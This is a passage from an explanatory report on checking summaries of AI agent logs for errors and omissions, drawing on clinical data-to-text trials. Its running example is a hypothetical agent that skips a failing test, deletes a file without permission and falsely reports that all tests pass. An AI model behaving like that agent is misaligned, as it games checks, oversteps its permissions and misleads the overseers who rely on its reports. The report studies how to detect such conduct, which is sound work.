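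The number of omissions annotators find depends heavily on their method. Anderson and colleagues found about 16 errors of all kinds per note, while the scribes that Draper and colleagues tested had a median of one to six omissions. Anderson and colleagues' consultations were almost twice as long, and one of their scribes was especially poor, but working through a list probably also reveals omissions that a general comparison with the transcript would miss. A fair comparison of two summarizing programs requires annotators to use the same list for both.

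In a 2026 pilot study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked notes on their own consultations for omissions. They had been in the room, so they might remember what was missing. Users of AI agents usually don't watch them work, so they can't notice an omission without going back to the log.

### A proposed scheme for agent logs

The proposed scheme below keeps Thomson and Reiter's six categories and adds three for problems that are especially likely in summaries of agent logs. Nobody has yet tested whether annotators can apply it consistently. All the faulty sentences describe the refund log.

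| Category | Faulty sentence | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "After the first edit, four tests failed." | Three tests failed (event 4) |
| Wrong name | "The agent deleted refund.py." | It deleted backup/refund_old.py (event 11) |
| Wrong word | "The agent removed the failing test." | It marked the test as skipped (event 9) |
| Misleading context | "After the second edit, only one test failed." | One test was already failing before the agent changed anything (event 2) |
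| Not checkable | "No other code used the deleted file." | The agent never searched for other uses |
| Other | "The agent edited refund.py, editing refund.py." | The sentence repeats itself |
| Omission | "The agent edited refund.py twice, skipped test_refund and reported that all tests pass." (the whole summary) | The agent also deleted a file (event 11) |
| Agent's claim reported as fact | "The agent fixed the refund bug." | Only the agent's closing report says so (event 12) |
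| Wrong order or cause | "The agent deleted the old file and then ran the tests, with no failures." | The last test run came before the deletion (events 10 and 11) |

In the older schemes, "The agent fixed the refund bug" could count as a wrong word or as not checkable. The developer couldn't learn from either label that the program had copied the agent's closing report. Because "fixed" can fit several categories, annotators should choose "agent's claim reported as fact" if the agent made the same unsupported claim in the log. Otherwise, they can make the fewest corrections, as Thomson and Reiter recommend.

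Errors of order and cause have their own category because annotators can check them against the log more easily than they can judge whether a sentence is misleading in general. "Misleading context" then covers true statements that mislead in some other way. Annotators will probably still disagree about these, so a developer should report them separately.

Annotators need a separate procedure to find omissions. Before reading the summary, they should read the log and list the events that the summary's reader needs to know about for a particular decision, starting with the must-report list described earlier. If they read the summary first, they may take its choice of events for granted. After making the list, they check whether the summary includes each event fully, partly or not at all.

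Human annotation is the most labor-intensive part of the work. If each statement in a summary has a pointer to the log, an annotator can check 150 words for false statements in a few minutes, however long the log is. To find omissions, the annotator has to know what is in the log. When a log is too long to read, annotators can use code to find deletions, skipped tests and similar events, then read a random sample of the rest. They will miss some omissions this way, so their count is a minimum.

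Annotators can grade severity by the effect on the reader's decision:

| Grade | Effect on the decision | Example for a user deciding whether to accept the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The summary gives four failures after the first edit instead of three |
| 2 | Extra work | The summary names the wrong file, and the user has to look up the right one |
| 3 | A wrong decision that the user can reverse | The summary omits the skipped test, and the user accepts the code |
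| 4 | A loss that the user can't reverse | The summary omits the deletion, and the user learns of it too late to recover the file |

These grades estimate possible harm, as the doctors' ratings did. The same omission could be grade 4 for one user and grade 1 for another who has a copy of the file.

### Errors in the summary and failures by the agent

Other schemes classify what went wrong in the agent's own work. TRAIL, the public collection of agent logs, labels failures such as faulty reasoning or poor planning. The skipped test and the false closing report in the refund log are failures of this kind.

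Researchers should count the agent's failures separately from errors in the summary. If an annotator marked an accurate sentence about the skipped test as an error, the summarization program would score worse for reporting misconduct. When a summary repeats the agent's false claim as fact, researchers should count the claim as both an agent failure and a summary error.

To judge how serious omissions are, developers need to know both how many events the summaries omit and how many occurred. Suppose agents delete a file without permission in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the summaries omit 8 of those deletions. Only 0.8% of the summaries contain this omission, but 40% of the unauthorized deletions are missing from the summaries. A developer can calculate the 40% only after someone has found all 20 deletions in the logs.

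## Automatic checks of a summary against its source

Thomson and Reiter paid about $30 to have three people check one basketball story. At that price, a company with 1,000 agent runs a week would spend $30,000 a week checking summaries, so programs have to do most of the checking. Programs find many false statements but are much worse at finding omissions.

### Why shared words don't show accuracy

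BLEU, which favoured the less accurate RotoWire system, and a similar score called ROUGE both count the words and phrases that a text shares with one written by a person. Suppose a reviewer has written this reference summary of the refund log:

> The agent skipped the failing test and then deleted a file.

The summary "The agent fixed the failing test and then deleted a file" shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, but the one different word reverses the outcome. Another program might write "It disabled test_refund instead of repairing it. Later, it removed refund_old.py." This summary is accurate but shares no words with the reference.

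Low overlap is a weak sign of error in practice too. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) looked for false answers by picking those that overlapped least with human-written ones, but annotators found that the source supported 2,101 of the 3,224 answers.

Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, explain that overlap scores are popular largely because they need little computing power, although many studies have found that other measures agree better with human judgement. In their own tests, overlap scores agreed well with human judgement on short answers, which allow few ways to word the same fact, whereas summaries allow far more. Overlap scores also need a reference text, and a reviewer who had already written one wouldn't need the program's summary.

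### Entailment checks

An entailment check compares a summary directly with its source, so it needs no reference summary. A model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) applies this check in both directions, first with the source data as the premise and then with the generated text as the premise.

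The program first turns each record into a simple sentence with a template. To look for hallucinations, it joins these sentences and tests whether the generated text follows from them. To look for omissions, it tests whether each sentence follows from the generated text. A check passes only if "follows" is the most probable of the three results.

In one of their examples, the data describe Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, but the text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area". The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the text implies the location and 0.04 that it implies Blue Spice is a pub, so the program reported the pub as an omission. It also reported a hallucination, because the data don't mention children.

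For the refund log, templates might produce "47 tests passed in the last run", "The last run skipped 1 test" and "The agent deleted backup/refund_old.py". If the summary is "All tests pass", the checks should give these results:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct result | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three records | "All tests pass" | Contradicts | Hallucination |
| "All tests pass" | "47 tests passed in the last run" | Neither | Omission |
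| "All tests pass" | "The last run skipped 1 test" | Contradicts | Omission |
| "All tests pass" | "The agent deleted backup/refund_old.py" | Neither | Omission |

The first check could easily go wrong if the premise also included the agent's claim at event 12, so the program should leave such claims out when it checks facts about the tests.

On short restaurant descriptions, the method agreed 93% of the time with a script written for that data. On WebNLG, it agreed with human ratings more than 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 disagreements from each collection and judged their method right in 45 and 42 of them, respectively, so its true accuracy is probably higher. But accuracy was only 70% on a small set of restaurant descriptions written by people, compared with 98% on one system's more uniform texts. Summaries by language models also vary in wording, which could similarly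 lower the method's accuracy.

If a log has 500 records and a good summary covers 10 of them, a program that checks for omissions will report 490. Dušek and Kasner recognized this problem and suggested checking only the records that the generator had selected. That would show whether the summary covers those records, but not whether they were the right ones to select. For agent logs, it would be better to check that the summary covers every item on a must-report list.

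The hallucination check needs the whole source as its premise, but its model can read only a few hundred words at a time. It also gives one verdict for the entire generated text, so a reviewer wouldn't know which sentence was wrong. Current language models can read far more, but a check is still easier when it can be limited to the relevant part of the log.

### The 2021 shared task

Thomson and Reiter ran a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same problem with the same data. They gave four teams 60 annotated basketball stories to develop their checkers, then tested the checkers on 30 more stories, which contained 622 mistakes.

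The best automatic checker, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, worked somewhat like an entailment check. It used rules to write true sentences about the game, found the ones most similar to each sentence in the story, and used a language model to mark the errors. Eurecom's checker turned claims into database queries, and the National Institute of Japanese Literature's combined rules with a trained classifier. Laval University's program highlighted suspicious passages for a human annotator, who made the final decisions.

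Recall is the share of the real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real errors.

| Type of error | Best automatic checker: recall | Precision | Laval's program with a person: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 75% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Wrong number | 78% | 75% | 86% | 88% |
| Wrong word | 51% | 48% | 68% | 73% |
| Misleading context | 0% | none reported | 75% | 40% |
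| Not checkable | 0% | none reported | 24% | 39% |
| All errors | 69% | 76% | 84% | 88% |

Without the person, Laval's program found 50% of the errors, and only a third of its reports were correct.

Every automatic checker missed the same 84 of the 622 mistakes. Of these, 26 involved comparisons, such as the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Another 14 were in statements such as "the only other Net to reach double figures", which a checker can verify only by looking at every player. Summaries of agent logs contain similar statements. To check "refund.py was the only file the agent changed", a program has to look at every edit and deletion in the run.

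These results are out of date, because the checkers are much weaker than current language models. The pattern is still useful, since human annotators also missed misleading context more often than wrong numbers.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can now mark errors in a text by following the same instructions as a human annotator. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with screened crowdworkers on 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the better models.

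The researchers then checked a sample of the annotations by hand. They judged 49.5% of the models' annotations correct, including 56.4% of those from models that reason before answering, compared with 45.3% of the crowdworkers' annotations. The comparison is rough because half of the models' sample came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. Some models marked rounded numbers as errors, and some wrongly reported that the data lacked wind speeds.

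Detailed guidelines helped. Asking Llama 3.3 to reason step by step did not help, because its reasoning led it to omit real errors, and its average fell from 2.4 to 0.8 annotations per text. All six models are now old.

Song and colleagues used two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mark errors. Their results agreed closely on which systems made more errors (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on how many errors each text contained (0.67). In the same 48 weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 7 misleading passages and Gemini marked 57. GPT-5.1's ranking of four systems also broadly matched that of human experts, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.94 depending on the kind of data. A developer could therefore use such a model to choose between two summarizing programs, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on it to judge a single summary.

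Some disagreements come from mistakes by human annotators. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined news summaries where two models had agreed with each other but not with the original human label. Two human adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from another. The adjudicators had read the models' explanations first, which may have influenced them, but the results still suggest that many of the original labels were wrong.

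### How one LLM judge compared with people

Vineis and colleagues had people and an LLM judge, Muse Spark 1.2, rate 86 narratives of agent runs. To rate faithfulness, the judge compared each narrative with the structured report from the full pipeline, while people compared it with the log. The table shows how many narratives the judge rejected out of those that people rejected.

| Question | Rejected by people | Also rejected by the judge |
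|---|---|---|
| Is the narrative faithful? | 16 | 14 |
| Is it complete? | 25 | 9 |
| Is it well written? | 16 | 7 |
| Is it good overall? | 33 | 11 |

Finding 14 of 16 unfaithful narratives is a good result, especially for a judge that had no access to the log. But it rated only 60% of all narratives faithful, while people rated 81% faithful. It must therefore have rejected about 34 narratives, about 20 of them wrongly.

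Only one false alarm concerned a narrative from the full pipeline. The judge compared the other narratives with a report they weren't based on, so it may have rejected true statements because the report didn't include them. This gives the pipeline's own narratives an advantage. A developer comparing several summarizing programs should avoid using one program's intermediate record as the standard for the rest.

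The judge was too lenient about completeness. It approved all 23 direct narratives, which the model had written straight from the log, although people found 7 of them incomplete. It also rated 83% of the direct narratives as good overall, while people rated only 22% as good. Vineis and colleagues suggest that the judge may give more weight to fluency than people do. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the judge approved the writing in only 48% of these narratives.

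### Checking for omissions one fact at a time

*AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness when it tested whether models could tell what someone had removed from a document. The models did poorly, and they did worse when less was missing. Those models are old, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar problem with clinical notes. It also cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness seems to be specific to machine judges.

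Checking one fact at a time works better than judging the whole summary at once. In an example from the same paper, a judge that assessed whole notes passed all three versions of a note, while a fact-by-fact check found something missing even from the supposedly complete version. A physician who judged the note blind agreed. For the refund log, a program should check whether the summary mentions that the agent deleted backup/refund_old.py, rather than whether the summary is complete.

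Someone still has to decide which facts to ask about. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) trained a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The program learned which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians usually include, and it flags any that a new summary leaves out. Each check takes less than 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13. Collections of human-written summaries are rare for agent logs, so for now the facts to check for have to come from a must-report list.

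In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) test whether a summary covers a chosen fact, without asking a judge about it. Their program changes the fact in the source, for example from one skipped test to three, and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't cover the fact. They describe the results as promising, but the method isn't yet ready to replace asking a judge directly.

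### Pointer checks

If each sentence in a summary cites log entries, a program can check it without searching the whole log. Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (*Information Needs in Code Review*, 2026) propose such citations for pull requests, which are code changes submitted for approval. Their code would confirm that each cited step exists and contains the quoted text, command or file path. It might not confirm that the step supports the claim, and they haven't yet tested the design with reviewers.

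Code can check some claims fully. It can compare "47 tests passed" with the test output, or a claim about which files changed with the list of changes. The second comparison is worthwhile because Estes and colleagues cite a study of 23,247 pull requests by agents in which the most common inconsistency was a description of work that the change didn't contain. They also want the summary to state whether each test came from the project or from a script the agent wrote, and whether the agent modified a test between runs. For the refund log, the summary would then mention event 9.

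For other claims, a language model can check whether the cited entries entail the sentence. It reads only those entries, so the length of the log no longer matters. A real citation doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined citations in agents' answers to biomedical questions. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but two LLM judges found that 15.9% and 10.6% of them didn't support the claim. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full text. In legal research, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models accepted citations to the right case but the wrong page.

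A sentence can also pass several checks and still mislead:

| Sentence and pointer | What the check confirms | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" (event 12) | The entry contains these words | They are the agent's own claim |
| "One test fails" (event 6) | The entry supports the sentence | A later run gave a different result |
| "No test failed in the final run" (event 10) | The entry supports the sentence | The run skipped one test |

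Code can catch the first problem if the log has source labels, and the second if it looks for later runs of the same tests. The third is harder to catch because the sentence is true, but checking the summary against a must-report list would show that it doesn't mention the skipped test. Only the list would catch a summary that left out the deletion, because there would be no sentence or pointer to check.

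### Dividing the work among code, models and people

Code should check everything it can, including numbers, file names, pointers and the events on the must-report list. These checks need little enough computation to run on every summary, and they give the same answer each time. A language model can then check whether the cited entries support each sentence and whether the summary mentions each required event. People should decide which events belong on the list, judge whether true statements give a misleading impression, and measure how often the automatic checks are wrong.

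Most of the summaries that a model flags may be faithful, so having people read them all could waste much of their time. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 summaries a week are unfaithful and that a judge performs as it did for Vineis and colleagues, flagging 14 of every 16 unfaithful summaries and 20 of every 70 faithful ones. It would flag about 18 unfaithful summaries and 280 faithful ones. If its false-alarm rate were 1 in 32, as it was for the full pipeline's narratives, it would flag only about 31 faithful ones. A developer should measure the false-alarm rate on the company's own summaries before sending flagged ones to people.

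People also need to read a random sample that includes summaries with no flags, since only these can reveal what the automatic checks miss. The size of the sample depends on how rare the errors are. If a fraction r of summaries contain a certain error, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) gives some idea of r. It examined summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of context. Two AI readers confirmed that 1.2 to 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction the record didn't support, such as a requirement to get approval. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1 to 1.3%. The true rates may be higher because the AI readers checked only summaries that a set of rules had flagged.

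| Share of summaries with the error | Chance of finding one in 50 | Chance of finding one in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% |

A company with 1,000 runs a week could reasonably start by checking 150 random summaries (15%) against their logs in the first week and 50 (5%) in each later week. At 15 minutes each, 50 summaries would take about 12 hours. Nobody has tested these figures on agent logs, but 150 is close to the number needed to measure a judge's accuracy. *CrossHallu* (2026) estimated a model's agreement with people to within about 5 percentage points from a sample of 180 answers.

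The number of summaries checked matters more than the percentage. A team with 40 runs a week would learn little from checking 5% of them, which is two summaries, and should probably check them all at first. Any team should return to the larger sample after changing the summarizing model, the prompt or the log format, because the earlier error rates may no longer apply.

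## Testing generated summaries on readers: ratings and decisions

Even when a summary passes every check against its log, readers may skip the sentence that matters or misunderstand it. Developers can find this out only by testing summaries on people. They can ask readers what they think of a text, as the SumTime team did with marine forecasts, or run a decision trial, an experiment that scores the decisions readers make from the text.

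Collecting ratings costs much less than testing decisions, and ratings were the usual method for a long time. When the BabyTalk team tested BT-45, Reiter and colleagues knew of no earlier evaluation of a data-to-text system that measured the quality of readers' decisions. Researchers had collected ratings, compared the wording with human texts, counted the corrections people made to drafts, or measured how well a text persuaded its readers.

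Ratings and decisions can point in opposite directions. In the neonatal studies, clinicians preferred graphs but made better decisions with text written by experts.

### Expert text against graphs

In 2005, Law and colleagues compared trend graphs like those on the ward's monitors with written descriptions of the same data. *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment. Forty neonatal doctors and nurses looked at periods from real babies' records, half shown as graphs and half as text. For each period, they chose what to do from a list of 18 actions, including doing nothing. Two experts had written the texts, which described the readings and any treatment but left out medical interpretation.

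Participants chose more of the appropriate actions when they had the text, and they took no longer to respond.

Reiter (2016), in *Text or Graphics?*, looks back on BabyTalk and the studies that led to it, and reports that clinicians preferred graphs even when they made better decisions with text. Asking only for their opinions would therefore have favoured the graphs. Reiter suggests that they may have preferred graphs partly because they were used to them. Preferences also differ between tasks. Reiter describes a student project that gave drivers feedback on speeding and similar behaviour. The drivers preferred a written report to a map of where they had gone wrong, though they really wanted both.

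A working ward could not use the 2005 result on its own, because some of the expert texts had taken several hours to write. BabyTalk's developers wanted to know whether computer-generated texts would help as much.

### How the BT-45 trial worked

The BT-45 trial used 35 staff from the neonatal unit at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh: nine senior doctors, nine junior doctors, nine senior nurses and eight junior nurses. Juniors had at most one year of experience in their speciality, and seniors had at least eight years.

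Each of the 24 cases covered about 45 minutes of a former patient's care. The researchers picked three cases for each of seven actions that staff had originally taken, such as adjusting the ventilation or checking the monitoring equipment. In the other three cases, staff had done nothing and the data showed no reason to act.

Each case came as graphs, as a human-written text and as a BT-45 text. For the human texts, a consultant and two experienced nurses each wrote a description, then agreed on a single version. A computer scientist who worked on medical AI read the agreed texts and asked for changes wherever one seemed to interpret the data clinically.

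A participant who saw the same baby twice might remember the first answer. The researchers therefore divided the cases into three sets of eight and rotated the formats, roughly like this:

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | Graphs | Human text | BT-45 text |
| Second participant | Human text | BT-45 text | Graphs |
| Third participant | BT-45 text | Graphs | Human text |

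Everyone saw every case once and used all three formats, so an easy set of cases or an unusually good doctor would have helped all three formats about equally. The researchers also varied the order of the formats, because people may improve with practice.

Participants saw one format per session and did not know that a program had written some of the texts. They had three minutes per case, mainly so that the ward could predict when they would be back. They ran out of time in only 10 of 840 cases.

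Participants who saw the graphs probably benefited from the markers below them, which they could click to read about events such as treatments. These markers covered only the events that the human text mentioned, so the experts had already done some of the content selection for these participants. A reviewer who opens a raw agent log gets no such help, so a trial that used this design for agent logs could understate the benefit of a summary.

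### Scoring a decision

Before the trial, the three clinicians who wrote the human texts sorted the 18 actions for each case into appropriate, inappropriate and neutral. Appropriate actions would benefit the baby, inappropriate ones could do harm, and neutral ones were unnecessary but harmless. The score for a case was the share of appropriate actions chosen minus the share of inappropriate ones.

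In the case with the repeated attempts to insert a venous line, there were four appropriate actions: adjust the monitoring equipment, comfort the baby, manage the temperature and analyse a blood sample. Two actions were neutral, and the other 12, including a blood transfusion and an X-ray, were inappropriate. A participant who chose two of the appropriate actions and one inappropriate one would score

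2/4 − 1/12 ≈ 0.42

The subtraction prevents people from scoring well by choosing everything. Someone who chose all 18 actions would score 1 − 1 = 0, and someone who picked actions at random would also average 0. The highest possible score is 1.

The formula gives every action of the same kind the same weight, however much it matters. In this case, an unnecessary blood transfusion lowers the score by 0.08, because it is one of 12 inappropriate actions, while forgetting to comfort the baby lowers it by 0.25. These weights are hard to defend as a measure of harm. In a trial with agent logs, the experts should weight the actions by severity, so that approving a change that deletes customer data lowers the score far more than asking for an unnecessary test.

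Another possible weakness is that the same three people wrote the human texts and decided the right answers. They tried to keep interpretation out of the texts, but they may have given more space to the facts that supported the actions they had in mind. Giving the two jobs to different people would be safer.

### What the trial found

| Average score | Graphs | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|---|
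| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All staff | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The human texts did better than both the graphs and BT-45's texts (p < 0.05 for each comparison). A test of all three formats together gave p = 0.06, just above that threshold. Participants varied a lot, which makes differences between formats harder to detect, so van der Meulen and colleagues also analyzed the results by case instead of by person. The human texts also did clearly better in that analysis (p < 0.005).

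An advantage of 0.06 over the graphs is modest. If each appropriate action is worth 0.25, as in the case above, that is about one more appropriate action in every four cases. Even with the human-written texts, staff scored far below the maximum. They couldn't examine the babies, which must explain some of the shortfall.

BT-45's texts and the graphs scored almost the same. They may not have been equally good, since a trial with 35 people could easily fail to detect a difference of a few hundredths, and even the human texts scored only six hundredths higher than the graphs. The result is still encouraging, because the staff used graphs like these at work and had never seen a BT-45 text.

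The average also obscures how much BT-45's results varied across the kinds of case, as described earlier. Reiter recalls that the program's texts worked better than the graphs for some data sets and worse for others, and he takes this as a reason to show both. That is plausible, but no one in the trial saw both together, and van der Meulen and colleagues thought the combination needed its own test.

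Junior nurses seem to have gained most from the human texts and least from BT-45's. Junior doctors scored slightly higher with BT-45 than with the human texts. With eight or nine people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, and the statistical tests found no reliable effect of staff group. Reiter, drawing on several studies, states more firmly that experienced clinicians read complex graphs much better than juniors do, perhaps because they are better at ignoring noise. The graph scores above fit his view but aren't strong evidence for it.

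Participants did not decide faster with text than with graphs. When their first choice was an appropriate action, they took an average of 73 seconds to make it with graphs, 77 with human-written texts and 79 with texts generated by BT-45, and the differences were not significant. Agent summaries should save much more time, because the alternative is often a log that takes hours to read. A trial should measure the time to the final decision, though, because a reviewer may form a first opinion in seconds and then spend half an hour checking it.

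Participants also volunteered comments. Some called BT-45's texts "awkward" or "inconsistent", and several complaints led the developers to the missing steps in its reports of blood oxygen. Others wanted bullet lists in both the BT-45 and human texts, especially for laboratory results. Nobody seems to have complained that BT-45 played down sensor faults. The developers discovered how much that mattered only when they broke the scores down by the action each case required.

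### BT-Nurse on the ward

Readers in the BT-45 study worked in a quiet room with old data. BT-Nurse, a later program that summarized twelve-hour nursing shifts, ran for two months on the same unit's live records and produced each summary in under a minute. Hunter and colleagues asked nurses to rate summaries about babies in their own care. Fifty-four of the unit's 93 nurses took part and gave 165 sets of ratings for 148 summaries.

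| The summary is ... | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 90.3% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Accurate | 70.3% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Helpful | 58.8% | 33.3% | 7.9% |

A developer who asked nurses only whether they understood the text would have thought the program was nearly finished. The figure for helpfulness was lower partly because BT-Nurse covered only two of the ten bodily systems that a full summary would include. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care*, the journal article on the project, reports that a version fit for deployment would still have taken considerable engineering.

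The nurses' free comments were more useful to the developers than the ratings. Most of them asked for missing content or pointed out errors. Only 11 were about language, all of them negative and most reflecting personal taste. One nurse wrote that the program had "picked up the change in HR trend that I had not noticed", which was about the closest the evaluation came to showing that a summary could affect a patient's care.

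These nurses were unusually well placed to judge the summaries. The outgoing nurse had just looked after the baby for a whole shift, and the incoming nurse had heard a spoken handover and could look at the charts. Outgoing nurses may have been better at finding errors, though. They disputed a summary's accuracy in 7 of 73 ratings, compared with 2 of 92 for incoming nurses. This could be chance, since the statistical analysis found no significant difference between the groups' answers, but it would also make sense if outgoing nurses noticed more because they had been there.

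Most users of AI agents are in a worse position than the incoming nurse, because they did not watch the run and their only handover comes from the agent. If they rate a summary as accurate, they can only mean that it sounds right. For example, a user who hasn't read the refund log might well rate "The agent fixed the refund bug, and all tests pass" highly on all three questions, because it is short, clear and good news, and then accept the code.

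Nurses' ratings of BT-Nurse's summaries also couldn't show whether nurses planned better care, or whether a summary had left out something the nurse didn't know either. The summaries couldn't be compared with human-written ones, because nurses on the unit did not write detailed shift reports. Hunter and colleagues recognized that a later trial would have to measure patient outcomes instead of nurses' opinions, but considered the program too unfinished for such a trial.

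Scoring a summary against a detailed list falls between asking readers for an overall rating and observing their decisions. The 2026 study *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* uses a rubric defined by clinicians to score each field of neonatal discharge summaries written with a language model. This is more precise than asking whether a summary is "accurate", and it can expose missing fields. The study was motivated partly by the danger that an incomplete summary leads staff to miss follow-up care. To measure that danger directly, researchers would have to give the summaries to the next doctor and see which follow-up the doctor orders.

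### Decisions under uncertainty

Decisions based on uncertain information are harder to score. Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) scored them with a game in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*. The player uses rain and temperature forecasts for four weeks to choose which of two places to send an ice-cream seller, then rates their confidence in the choice on a ten-point scale. More confident players win more money if they are right and lose more if they are wrong. The game determines whether it rains by drawing at random from the forecast probabilities.

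The 442 players saw graphs, text, or both. One kind of text followed World Meteorological Organization guidelines, which attach fixed phrases to ranges of probability, so a 30% chance of rain became "rain being possible - less likely than not". The other imitated television forecasters and described the same weather as "Mainly dry with sunny spells".

| Format | Average winnings | Average confidence | Average winnings, women only |
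|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 81 | 78.5% | 61 |
| Text | 101 | 66.0% | 114 |
| Graphs and text | 118 | 83.7% | 118 |

People who had only text won about a quarter more than people who had only graphs, although they felt less confident. As in the neonatal study, readers' feelings about a format were a poor guide to how well they decided with it. A company that chose between kinds of summary by asking its reviewers how confident they felt could easily choose the worse one.

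Adding text to graphs helped (p = 0.03), and this was the clearest result. Text alone did not differ significantly from text with graphs. The two kinds of text did not differ significantly either, which is a little surprising because "mainly dry" leaves out the probability. Perhaps the guideline phrases don't help much, or perhaps the study was too small to detect a difference.

Gkatzia and colleagues conclude that a program should adapt to its users, because nearly all of the benefit went to women, while men won similar amounts with every format. I am somewhat more cautious about that conclusion than about the main result, because the same analysis found that gender did not predict scores overall.

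Winnings are also a noisy measure of decision quality. A player can sensibly choose the place with a 30% chance of rain over one with a 60% chance, then lose money because it rained. Scoring each choice by its expected winnings would have removed the luck. Similarly, with agent logs, a user who accepts the refund code without looking into the deleted file has made a careless decision, even if nobody turns out to need the file. The BT-45 trial avoided this problem because experts had judged the actions in advance.

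### How much depends on the design

The advantage of expert text over graphs appeared in two experiments with different cases, which is more replication than most findings about generated text have. Text still scored higher when van der Meulen and colleagues re-scored the 2005 data with their own formula. But the replication was not very independent, because the two teams overlapped and 12 of the 35 participants had taken part in the first experiment about three years earlier. A trial by other researchers at another hospital would be better evidence.

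The result also depends on the measure. Van der Meulen and colleagues tried two others, which correspond to recall and precision. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions and 12 inappropriate ones, and two participants respond as follows:

| | Cautious participant | Bolder participant |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 2 appropriate | 3 appropriate, 1 inappropriate |
| Share of appropriate actions chosen (recall) | 50% | 75% |
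| Share of choices that were appropriate (precision) | 100% | 75% |
| Trial score | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The human texts again did better than the other formats on recall, but precision did not differ significantly. The texts therefore seem to have helped staff think of more things to do, without making them noticeably better at avoiding mistakes. Precision may matter more for a user who mostly needs to avoid approving bad code. Researchers should also choose their main measure before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their system.

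Some of the ratings were loosely defined. For incoming nurses, "helpful" meant helpful for planning care. For outgoing nurses, it meant helpful for writing a shift summary, which nurses on the unit did not normally do in detail. The overall figure of 58.8% combines the two. "Accurate" was vague too, since a nurse who found one wrong reading in an otherwise correct summary could reasonably have agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Nurses rated about three summaries each on average, and the main statistical test counted every rating separately, so a few nurses who gave unusually high or low ratings could have had a large influence.

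Even basic facts about a trial can be hard to establish afterwards. A conference paper by Hunter and colleagues lists 31 participants in the BT-45 trial and the full report lists 35, yet both give the same three average scores. There may be a simple explanation, but anyone wanting to repeat the trial would have to ask the researchers which number was right.

### A decision trial for agent summaries

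Most of the BT-45 design would work for agent logs. Experts read each log in full and sort the possible actions before anyone sees a summary. For the refund log, suppose they judge two actions appropriate: sending the code back so that test_refund can run again, and finding out whether anyone needs backup/refund_old.py. Accepting the code as it is would be the one inappropriate action, and reinstalling the package would be neutral. Three summaries might then lead to these choices:

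| Summary | Likely choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent fixed the refund bug, and all tests pass." | Accept the code | 0/2 − 1/1 = −1 |
| "The agent skipped test_refund, which was still failing." | Send the code back | 1/2 − 0/1 = 0.5 |
| "The agent skipped test_refund, which was still failing, and deleted backup/refund_old.py." | Send the code back and ask about the file | 2/2 − 0/1 = 1 |

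The choices are guesses, and a real trial would probably contradict some of them. Some users may accept the code after reading the third summary because they are in a hurry or don't know what a skipped test means, and checking the text would not reveal that.

The trial should compare the summary with what reviewers would otherwise use, which is often the agent's closing report or the log with a search tool. It also needs many clean runs. Otherwise, a summary that makes every run sound suspicious would score well, because sending the code back would nearly always be the right decision.

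The number of reviewers depends on how small a difference the developer cares about. If d is the difference in average score and s is how much that difference varies from one person to another (its standard deviation), a trial in which everyone uses both formats needs about

n = 7.85 × (s/d)²

people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. The BT-45 results imply that s was about 0.16 when each person judged eight cases per format. To detect a difference of 0.06, like the one between human texts and graphs, a new trial would need about 56 people. To detect half that difference, it would need more than 220. A summary that hides a skipped test should have a much larger effect than that, so a developer could probably catch the worst failures with a far smaller group.

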